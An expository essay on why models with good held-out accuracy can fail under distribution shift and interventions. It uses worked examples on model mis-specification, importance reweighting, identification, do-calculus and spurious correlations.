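# Why a Model That Predicts Observed Data Well Can Fail Under Interventions and Distribution Shift

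## What does good predictive performance measure?

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case (its inputs) to forecast something still unknown (the outcome). Banks use such models to forecast from an applicant's income and debts whether she will repay a loan, and online shops use them to guess what a customer will buy next. To build one, an analyst picks a family of candidate rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and has a computer search for the parameter values that give the best forecasts on a sample of past cases. The analyst then checks the fitted model on cases not used in the search. A model can do very well on this check and still go badly wrong later, when conditions have changed or somebody acts on the forecast and so changes them, partly because of what the check measures.

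### The held-out test

Machine learning turns on "one simple trick", writes Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: split the data into one part for training and another for testing. For each case in the test part the analyst computes a loss, a number for how bad the forecast was. With yes-or-no outcomes the loss can be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out cases with inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the average loss is

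$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this the empirical error. It is useful because it estimates the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average loss over infinitely many new cases drawn from the probability distribution that produced the sample. That distribution is the observed distribution, and a model's predictive performance is its average loss or accuracy on new data from it.

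Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring a model's expected error from its empirical error. The test cases must be independent of the model, so they cannot include data used to fit it. They must also be drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.), and there must be enough of them.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a fairly precise answer to how many test cases are enough. *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, lecture slides by Gerchinovitz, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors in the sample lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true share. At 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test cases and 1.4 points for 10,000. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases, as *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook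 *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a linear equation, a neural network or a table of memorised answers. That generality is much of its appeal, but it also means that a good score is compatible with almost anything going on inside the model.

The condition that all cases come from one distribution is the hard one to check. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that may decline to answer, certified with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted images would stay below targets such as 5%, then measured a rate of about 2% on the test set. The certificate covers only clean images from the same source as the calibration images. The paper adds that accuracy can change even on a nominally identical new test set, and that its experiments can't verify the i.i.d. assumption. In general, the statistical guarantee depends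 on an assumption about where future cases will come from, which the test data can't establish.

### Shifts and interventions

Distribution shift is any difference between the observed distribution and the one in which people later use the model. Packt's textbook chapter *Being robust against dataset shift* reports that such shifts occur in most working systems because engineers can hardly include every future condition in the training data and most data change over time.

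It helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and ask which factor has changed.

- Under covariate shift the inputs $P(x)$ change and the relation $P(y \mid x)$ stays put. Suppose a navigation app's travel-time model rests on weekday rush hours, and a driver now sets out at three on a Sunday morning. The roads work as before, but the model's data contain few such trips.
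- Under label shift the outcome frequencies $P(y)$ change, while each outcome still goes with the same mix of inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of diagnosing illness from symptoms while the illness becomes more or less common.
- Under concept shift the relation between input and outcome itself changes. A model that predicts rent from floor area goes stale as rents rise, though the flats are the same size as ever.

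An example with invented numbers illustrates label shift. In summer, 5% of a clinic's patients have flu. A cough occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it, so only about 30% of coughing patients have flu, and the most accurate rule is to predict "no flu" for everyone. This rule is right for 95% of summer patients, including held-out ones, no matter how many the clinic tests. In winter, the share of patients with flu rises to 30%, although flu causes coughs as often as before. Now 77% of coughing patients have flu. The summer rule is right for only 70% of patients, while predicting flu whenever a patient coughs, and no flu otherwise, would be right for 87%.

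Covariate shift does harm when a model captures the relation between inputs and outcome only where the training data lie, as a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve does. It would not harm a model that had the relation right everywhere.

An intervention is an action that sets a variable, or changes a rule, from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop it. An intervention is one way to cause a distribution shift, and they note that the resulting errors can be arbitrarily large. In their comparison of model types, purely statistical models can be learned from data alone and predict well on i.i.d. data, but aren't guaranteed to predict well under interventions or distribution shift.

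Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define ordinary accuracy as the expected loss under the observed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and interventional accuracy as the same expected loss under $\mathcal{D}^{I}$, the distribution after an intervention. A held-out sample from $\mathcal{D}$ estimates only ordinary accuracy. To draw any conclusion about interventional accuracy, an analyst has to add assumptions about what the intervention leaves unchanged.

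Much planning depends on exactly this kind of forecast. How many people would ride a city's buses if the fare were zero, when the city has always charged one? A forecast of what would happen under conditions or rules that were not in force during data collection is a counterfactual prediction. (Schölkopf and colleagues use "counterfactual" more narrowly, for questions in hindsight, such as whether a particular patient would have had heart failure had they taken up exercise a year earlier.)

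### Steinhardt's argument

In the cases so far, the analyst wants to forecast something that people can eventually observe, such as flu or bus passengers. Often, though, the object of interest is not in the data at all. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt builds a general argument on this point in his essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. The essay first appeared on his blog, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) cites it with the date 10 January 2017. In November 2018 the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, republished it in a sequence on value learning, the project of getting machines to infer what people want. According to an editor's note, it was included because any hand-written model of human biases will be incomplete, and the essay describes what goes wrong with incomplete models.

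Steinhardt begins with three kinds of inquiry in which the thing sought is modeled as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Scientists often care less about the next measurement than about which theory it supports. Economists who advise on policy want to know what would happen under a policy that has not yet been enacted. Engineers who want a self-driving car to share an expert driver's priorities can record the driver's actions but not the priorities. Intelligence is a familiar example of a latent variable, since examiners infer it from answers to test questions.

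The argument also depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true process. For example, a model might give a basketball player the same chance $\theta$ of scoring on every free throw. The model is well-specified if her chance really is constant, but mis-specified if she tires as practice goes on, because then no single $\theta$ is right. Models are usually mis-specified, and according to the notes *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, there are very few situations in which one should believe a model is well-specified.

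A regression model assigns probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to outcomes given inputs. Fitting it means choosing the best-fitting parameter, the $\theta$ that maximises $\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. If the model is well-specified, and some technical conditions hold, this choice converges on the true parameter as the data grow. A mis-specified model has no true parameter. Steinhardt objects to defining the best-fitting value as correct in that case, because it may forecast badly in very different settings, and a coefficient that helps prediction may not describe any causal effect.

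His other case is subtler. A structural model places a latent variable $z$ between input and outcome: a shopper's circumstances $x$ shape her preferences $z$, and these produce her purchase $y$. The analyst can always sum over the possible values of $z$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(y, z \mid x),$$

and so obtain a reduced-form model, which relates purchases to circumstances and leaves preferences out. Fitting the structural model to purchases tests only this sum. An analyst who then reads off the fitted distribution of $z$ as the shopper's real preferences is relying on a label. Real preferences may well exist, which makes the mistake tempting, but writing "utility" beside a symbol doesn't tie the symbol to them. Steinhardt's illustrations are shoppers who want cold drinks on hot days, in data without the temperature, and, with more at stake, bidders at timber auctions whose rules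 the seller may want to change.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that a model may predict a person's choices well and still fail to identify what the person values. This can happen when the model assumes near-optimal choice, because people depart from optimal behaviour in systematic ways.

The argument shows that predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee correct latent variables. It doesn't establish that accurate models usually get them wrong, or by how much, and a mis-specified model may be close enough for the purpose at hand. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a larger conclusion only in combination with further assumptions. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ the assumptions and $I$ the inference. In this notation, Steinhardt objects that people infer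 $I$ from $M(F)$ without stating $A$.

### Why more data need not help

The best-known problem with fitted models is overfitting. A model that is too flexible for the amount of data available fits the noise as well as the pattern. Held-out data reveal this because the noise in new cases is different. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) describes the usual precaution of tracking the loss on a held-out set during training and stopping when it starts to rise. More data also fix the problem, because noise averages out as the sample grows if the model family stays fixed.

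Steinhardt argues that the problems he describes differ in kind from overfitting because they persist however much data the analyst collects. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture on failed data-mining projects also lists overfitting separately from changes in the relationship between features and outcome. Testing on held-out data is a good way to detect overfitting but a poor way to detect these other problems, because the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases and share its peculiarities.

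One of his examples doesn't clearly separate non-causal prediction from overfitting, though. To show that prediction isn't causation, he cites the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate. A reader replied that this correlation looks like a coincidence, the kind found by searching enough data series for a match, so a model that relies on it is just overfitting. The reader is right about this example, since further years of data would probably break the match. The general claim needs a correlation that persists in new data, such as the one between siblings' eye colours, which another reader suggested.

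A further objection in the same discussion was that the real culprit is limited data: either there are too few, or they are plentiful but not rich enough to pin down the latent variables, and the latter happens only in mis-specified models. The last part goes too far. Suppose a shop always runs its discounts and its advertisements in the same weeks, and that sales truly follow

$$\text{sales} = a + b \cdot \text{discount} + c \cdot \text{advertisement} + \text{noise},$$

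where discount and advertisement are each 1 in promotion weeks and 0 otherwise. The model is well-specified. But the data fix only the sum $b + c$. If promotions add 30 sales a week, then "discounts add 30 and advertisements nothing" fits exactly as well as the reverse, after ten weeks or ten thousand. The two versions give the same forecast for every future promotion week and opposite advice about dropping the discount. What is missing is identification, the property that unlimited data of the available kind would fix the quantity of interest uniquely, given the assumptions. It is among the technical conditions that Steinhardt's statement about well-specified models leaves in the background.

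A model can have at least three separate problems that a properly measured held-out score doesn't reveal. One is that the true process may lie outside the model family, as with the basketball player who tires, and this calls for a better family. Another is that several explanations may fit equally well, as in the shop, and this calls for a different kind of data, such as a few weeks of advertising without discounts. *Discussion* (Imai, 2021) gives a social science example of this second problem. Researchers often estimate a latent factor such as depression or well-being from several observed indicators and then interpret its association with an outcome causally, although the factor model cannot distinguish between two causal diagrams. Further analysis can resolve some of these ambiguities. The work Imai was discussing, for example, derives a statistical test of the causal interpretation.

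A predictor may also have no effect on the outcome. An association that helps prediction in the observed data without reflecting such an effect is a spurious correlation. It usually arises from a confounder, a common cause of both variables. For example, siblings' eye colours are correlated because siblings share parents. This can happen even when the model family is correct and the probabilities are unique. A table giving the chance that one sibling has blue eyes for each eye colour in the other could be exactly correct, and would predict as well as any forecast based on that information, both in this year's families and in next year's. But giving one sibling coloured contact lenses would not change the other's eye colour.

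## Why does a wrong model that fits well go wrong elsewhere, even with unlimited data?

Steinhardt illustrates mis-specification with a graph of a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. We can calculate the line's error exactly, and it is worse than it looks on the graph.

A car's braking distance on a given road grows roughly with the square of its speed. Let $x$ be the speed in units of 50 km/h and $y$ the braking distance as a multiple of the distance at 50 km/h, so that $y = x^2$. An analyst who doesn't know this has measurements only from town driving, with speeds spread evenly between 0 and 50 km/h, so $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. She fits a line, $y = a + bx$.

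### The line and the curve

The best line minimises the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(x^2 - a - bx)^2]$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives two equations:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}[x], \qquad \mathbb{E}[x^3] = a\,\mathbb{E}[x] + b\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

On $[0,1]$ the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are $1/2$, $1/3$ and $1/4$. The equations become $1/3 = a + b/2$ and $1/4 = a/2 + b/3$, with the solution $b = 1$, $a = -1/6$. The best line is therefore $y = x - 1/6$, and its mean squared error is

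$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{180}.$$

The variance of $y$ is $4/45$, so $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for, is $1 - (1/180)/(4/45) = 15/16$, or about 0.94. Most analysts would be happy with that fit. A held-out sample of town speeds would give about the same figure, and a larger sample would estimate it more precisely.

Now she uses the line for speeds between 50 and 100 km/h. The same integral from 1 to 2 is $241/180$, so the error is 241 times as large. On average the forecast is too short by 1, which is the whole braking distance at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h the line predicts 1.83, but the true distance is 4. If she had fitted a line to the faster speeds instead, she would have got $y = 3x - 13/6$, again with an error of $1/180$, and an $R^2$ of 0.99. This slope is three times the first one, although the relation between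 speed and braking distance is the same.

| Best line | Speeds used to fit it | Error on $[0,1]$ | Error on $[1,2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x - 1/6$ | $[0,1]$ | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| $3x - 13/6$ | $[1,2]$ | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| $2x - 2/3$ | $[0,2]$ | 16/180 | 16/180 |

The compromise line in the last row has the same error in both ranges, but that error is 16 times larger than a specialised line's error in its own range.

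The error depends on how far the inputs shift. If the new speeds are uniform on $[c, 1+c]$, the first line's error is $1/180 + c^2/3 + c^4$. A shift of $c = 0.1$, to speeds between 5 and 55 km/h, raises the error by a factor of only 1.6, so a mis-specified model can still be serviceable near the inputs it was fitted to.

None of this is overfitting, since the calculation uses the exact distribution of $x$, which amounts to having unlimited data.

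### Which parameter does fitting find?

The same thing happens with models other than straight lines. The usual way to fit a probability model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the $\theta$ that maximises $\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982), Halbert White showed that when the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate, but that limit may not be the quantity the analyst wants, and the standard statistical tests are invalid.

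Lecture notes from Stanford identify the limit in two lines of algebra, and the argument carries over to regression. For a given input $x$, write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true distribution of outcomes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,[p(y \mid x)/p_\theta(y \mid x)]$ over true outcomes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first term on the right doesn't contain $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence. With many inputs, fitting minimises its average over the inputs in the data:

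$$\theta^*(P_X) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

This $\theta^*$ is the best-fitting parameter, and its definition includes the input distribution $P_X$. Suppose braking distances scatter around the curve with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the model is a line plus the same noise. The divergence at speed $x$ is then $(x^2 - a - bx)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)$, so maximum likelihood picks the same lines as least squares did above. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book, describes this as asking only for convergence to the best approximation to the truth. Here, "best" means best for the inputs in the data.

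Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state this precisely for linear regression in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. Among populations with the same average outcome at each input, the best-fitting line depends on the input distribution if and only if that average is not a linear function of the inputs. Studies can therefore seem to contradict each other even when each has correctly estimated the best line for its own data. For example, a team that measures braking at town speeds might report a slope of 1, while another that measures it at motorway speeds reports 3. The cause is easy to spot with one input, but Buja and colleagues warn that with several it can become virtually impossible to diagnose if the studies publish only separate summaries of each variable.

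A narrow range of inputs also makes a wrong model look right. The best line's error over a range of width $w$ is $w^4/180$, so cutting the range to a quarter divides the error by 256. With the scatter assumed here and 1,000 cases between 0 and 12.5 km/h, the best line would have a smaller error than the true curve in more than a third of samples, and no reasonable check would reject the line. In models with many inputs, the residuals also tend to look the way the model assumes they should, whatever the real errors are like, a point Buja and colleagues take from earlier work by Mammen.

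The usual standard errors also give little warning. If the true relationship is curved, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even without noise, because the inputs fall in different places each time, and the textbook formula leaves this out. In data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the share of industrial property had a $t$-value of 2.8 by the textbook formula, which would normally count as clear evidence of an association. A formula that allows for mis-specification reduced it to 1.5. Even the corrected standard error only measures how precisely the sample locates the best line for the observed inputs, so it can be tiny when the line's predictions at 100 km/h are useless.

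The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the argument to other kinds of regression and defines a model as mis-specified if its best-fitting parameter depends on the distribution of the inputs. The analyst can check for this with the data she already has by fitting one line to speeds below 25 km/h and another to speeds above. With enough data the slopes come out near 0.5 and 1.5, which shows that the linear model is mis-specified.

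### Reweighting the old data

If the best-fitting parameter depends on the inputs, an obvious remedy is to make the old inputs resemble the new ones. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each case gets a weight equal to the ratio of the new input density to the old,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

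and the analyst minimises the weighted loss. This works because the old density cancels:

$$\int p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \int p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$. The weighted average over old cases therefore estimates the loss on new ones, provided that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. Shimodaira showed that for a mis-specified model these weights are the best choice in large samples, while for a correct model equal weights are best.

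Suppose the analyst had data on all speeds up to 100 km/h and wanted forecasts for the upper half of that range. Giving cases below 50 km/h weight 0 and the others weight 2 moves the fit from $2x - 2/3$ to $3x - 13/6$ and reduces the error in the upper half from $16/180$ to $1/180$. The new line is still a wrong model, but it is the best line for the upper half.

With only town speeds, the method cannot choose a line. Every observed case lies where the new density is zero, so every weight is zero and every line has a weighted loss of zero. The method requires that the new inputs fall only where the old ones could, a condition that Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) state formally in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*

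A small overlap meets the requirement but is often not much better than none. If 1% of the old cases lie above 50 km/h, each of them gets a weight of 100, and a sample of 1,000 effectively shrinks to about ten cases. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, note that this can make the weighted fit rather unstable, and consider making the weights less uneven by raising them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

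The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and scores the forecasts on it. In their simulation they fitted a line to a curved function, with 150 training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and repeated this 1,000 times. Choosing $\lambda$ by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356. Applying the density weights to the cross-validation scores as well reduced it to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing $\lambda$ on the test error itself. So relying on the held-out score can lead to choosing a worse model, as well as misjudging how good the chosen one is.

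### Would a more capable learner find the curve?

One reader of Steinhardt's essay pointed out that choosing a model other than a line would solve the problem in the example. Another argued that a system able to learn human values would have to be good at science generally, so it wouldn't keep fitting lines to an obvious parabola with noise. It would try other curves, update quickly towards the quadratic, and continue until it found a model that appeared well-specified.

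Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well-specified. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, report the criticism that a complex enough model makes reweighting unnecessary. They answer that very complex models have huge variance, so analysts have to settle on an intermediate complexity, and they would choose that complexity by ordinary cross-validation, which is biased under a shift.

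The readers are right about the example itself. With noise of 0.2 and 1,000 cases spread over $[0,1]$, the line would practically never beat the quadratic. Flexibility also helps more generally. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, whose models range from straight lines to very flexible curves. They found that the fit still converges to the best approximation for the *training* inputs when the truth lies outside the model family, for instance because the true function has a jump and the family contains only smooth functions. But the best approximation in a richer family is closer to the truth, so the inputs matter less.

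The harder problem is that we can judge whether a model "appears to be well-specified" only on the observed range. On $[0,1]$, the wave $2.12\,(1 - \cos x)$ and the hanging-chain curve $1.88\,(\cosh x - 1)$ each differ from the true curve, $x^2$, by about 0.008 (root mean square), a twenty-fifth of the noise. With 1,000 cases, each would have a smaller error than the true curve in about one sample in four. At 100 km/h ($x = 2$), however, the wave gives 3.0, the true curve 4 and the chain 5.2. Further out, the wave turns downwards and the chain grows exponentially. Neural networks with equal test accuracy can likewise diverge under a shift.

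With 100,000 cases, we could easily tell these three curves apart, but halving the range would require roughly 250 times as many. Other curves would remain indistinguishable however much data we collected within the range. For example, a car whose brakes overheat when it stops from high speed might follow $x^2$ exactly up to 50 km/h and need a longer distance than $x^2$ predicts above that. Measurements below 50 km/h, however precise, can't show whether a car behaves this way. A learner that prefers simple formulas will choose $x^2$ and often be right, but it relies on that preference because the data can't distinguish the curves.

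A flexible learner avoids mis-specification but has an identification problem instead, because the data can't determine which of several equally well-fitting models is correct. This is still an improvement in many cases, since knowledge from other sources can sometimes identify the right one.

We have such knowledge about braking. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, and brakes that apply a constant force need a distance proportional to that energy to stop the car. Knowing this gives an engineer a reason to trust the quadratic at 100 km/h, which the town measurements couldn't have given her.

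### When a change of inputs is harmless

With enough data, a change in the distribution of inputs does no harm if the model is well-specified, the data identify its parameters, and the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3* and credits the idea to Shimodaira. In a well-specified model, the true parameter makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence zero at every input. The average divergence is then zero however the inputs are distributed, so the same parameter is best for every input distribution.

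The shift still has a cost in finite samples. Ge and colleagues show that the extra loss on the new inputs is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much information the old inputs carry about the parameters, $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the new inputs, and $n$ is the number of cases. They also prove that no method beats plain maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor.

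For a quadratic fitted to town speeds, the trace is 3 if the speeds stay the same and 255 if they move to $[1,2]$, so the shift makes the estimation error 85 times larger. With 1,000 cases and noise of 0.2, this error adds about 0.01 to the mean squared error on the faster speeds, and with 100,000 cases it adds about 0.0001. The line's error on those speeds stays 1.34 above the noise, no matter how many cases she collects.

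The other two conditions can fail even when the formula is right. In the shop that always discounts and advertises in the same weeks, the separate effects of discounts and advertising aren't identified, so the model can't forecast a week with a discount and no advertising. On a wet road, braking distance still grows with the square of speed, but with a larger coefficient. A quadratic fitted on dry roads would underestimate wet-road braking distance at every speed, including the speeds in the data.

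## Why can a correlation that predicts well mislead about the effect of an intervention?

The line fitted to braking distances failed at high speed because it had the wrong shape. Even when the fitted probabilities are exactly right, a forecast can fail if someone uses them to predict the result of an action.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum, $X$, and the difference between them, $Y$. The difference is zero in one roll out of six. But if the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certain to be zero, and $P(Y=0 \mid X=2) = 1$. Now suppose the reporter announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The difference is still zero in only one roll out of six, so $P(Y=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(X=2)) = 1/6$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(X=2)$, associated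 with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets $X$ to 2 rather than observing it.

Fitting a model to observed cases estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. Anyone deciding whether to change $X$ needs $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$, the probability of $y$ when $X$ is set to $x$. As $x$ changes, one of these probabilities can rise while the other falls. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so 74% of treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of untreated ones.

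In the hospital's records, then, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones. Yet if everyone took the drug only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody did. Writing $r$ for resistance, we can see where the difference comes from:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(y \mid x, r)\,P(r \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_r P(y \mid x, r)\,P(r).$$

Both formulas average the same survival rates, but with different weights. The survival rate in the records depends on how common resistance is among patients who got treatment $x$, while the rate under a policy of giving everyone $x$ depends on how common it is among all patients. Under the doctors' practice, 44% of patients survive, more than under either uniform policy. Real hospital records can mislead in a similar way. For example, asthma can seem to protect pneumonia patients because those with asthma got more intensive care.

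### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The parents of $X$ are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a mechanism, an equation that gives its value from its parents and from background factors the model leaves unexplained. The graph and these equations together form a structural causal model. In the drug example, arrows run from resistance to blood pressure, from blood pressure to the drug, from the drug to survival, and directly from resistance to survival.

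Bareinboim and colleagues represent an intervention by replacing one variable's equation with a constant and keeping all the other equations. In the graph, this removes every arrow into that variable and keeps the arrows from it to other variables. When officials order the drug for everyone, blood pressure no longer affects who gets it, so the arrow from blood pressure to the drug disappears. The drug still affects survival as before. The idea comes from econometrics, where Haavelmo used it in 1943 and Strotz and Wold later called it "wiping out".

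Keeping the other equations unchanged is an assumption, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes may be distributed differently in the two countries, but the average temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same, because altitude affects temperature through the same physics. The likely altitude of a station given its temperature is not stable in this way, because it depends on how many stations each country has put on mountains.

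The notation can also hide an ambiguity. Dieting, exercise and surgery could all bring people's weight to 70 kg but might affect their health differently, so the question of how setting weight to 70 kg affects health has no single answer until someone specifies the method. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model arguably needs a list of possible interventions as well as its equations. *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on the Columbia University statistics blog, goes further and expresses doubt that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct.

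### A thermometer in a shed

We can work out exactly how much damage an intervention does to a good forecast in a small example. Let $X_1$ be the outdoor temperature, $Y$ the temperature in an unheated shed, and $X_2$ the reading of a cheap thermometer in the shed, all in degrees above or below their averages. Suppose that $X_1$ is standard normal and that

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

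where the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. The equations are a version of an example by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

The outdoor temperature and the thermometer reading each differ from the shed temperature by an independent error of variance 1, so the best forecast is their average, $\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2$. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_Y - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_2$, which has a mean square of $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$, compared with 1.0 for the outdoor temperature alone. The average therefore predicts much better on held-out days, and it is the right rule to use as long as nobody tampers with the thermometer.

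Suppose someone sets the thermometer reading at random, independently of the shed, while keeping its mean and its variance of 3 (from the outdoor temperature and the two noise terms). This removes the arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$. The combined rule's error becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \varepsilon_Y - \tfrac{1}{2}X_2$, whose mean square is $1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2.0$.

| Rule | Error with the thermometer left alone | Error with its reading set at random |
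|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2$ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| $X_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always guess the mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best rule has become no better than ignoring all the inputs, though every reading still lies in the familiar range. Larger interventions do more harm. Holding a match to the bulb until the reading goes from 0 to 10 raises the forecast by 5 degrees and leaves the shed as it was. (A large patio heater would warm the shed too, but that is a different intervention, since it also changes the equation for $Y$.)

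The coefficient on $X_1$ isn't an effect either. If the weather warms by 10 degrees, the shed warms by 10, not by the 5 you would predict from a coefficient of one half. The coefficient measures how the shed's temperature differs between days with different outdoor temperatures but the *same* thermometer reading, and a change in the weather changes the reading too.

Arjovsky and colleagues let the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ change in any way, while keeping the noise in $Y$ within a fixed limit. In the worst case, only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has a finite error. But the harder the shed temperature is to predict from the weather, the less weight fitting puts on $X_1$. If $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 9, for example, the best-fitting rule puts nine tenths of its weight on the thermometer. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that no method that only minimises training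 error would work in such a setting. Comparing several environments can help find the stable rule, though *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that this gets harder as the environments become more alike.

### Where spurious correlations come from

The thermometer helps to predict the shed temperature because the shed affects the thermometer. This is reverse causation. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of an online shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack, though she almost certainly already has a laptop. Knowing about either purchase reduces our uncertainty about the other by the same amount, so the direction of the effect doesn't matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal for the recommendation because that is an intervention.

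Coincidence is another source of misleading correlations, and Steinhardt's example of margarine and divorce probably belongs here. The reader who objected to it added that if the example was meant to be about causation, choosing different parameters couldn't solve the problem, which would mean the fault lay with the kind of model and not the criterion for fitting it. But in the shed example, different parameters do solve the problem. The weights 1 and 0 belong to the same family of rules as 1/2 and 1/2, but fitting doesn't select them because their error on the observed data is twice as large.

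A third source is a common cause, as with siblings' eye colours. Ilya Shpitser gave this example in a comment on Steinhardt's essay, replying to the remark that some people define a causal relationship as a robust statistical correlation. He called the eye colours "pretty stable, but not causal". This is a good counterexample to the definition if "robust" means that the correlation appears in one population after another. It is a weaker objection to Steinhardt's own proposal, which is to trust parameters that predict well in a wide variety of situations, including the one where somebody carries out the intervention (here, the coloured contact lenses).

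Finally, the way cases are selected for a dataset can create a correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a collection restricted to films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies get but only excellent horror films do. For illustration, suppose there are 100 films of each genre, half of each are good, and all the comedies but only the good horror films qualify. Every horror film in the collection is then good, but only half of the comedies are. A studio that switched to horror on this evidence would be no more likely to make a good film. The correlation will hold in any amount of new data collected under the same rule, but it will disappear when someone applies the model to all films.

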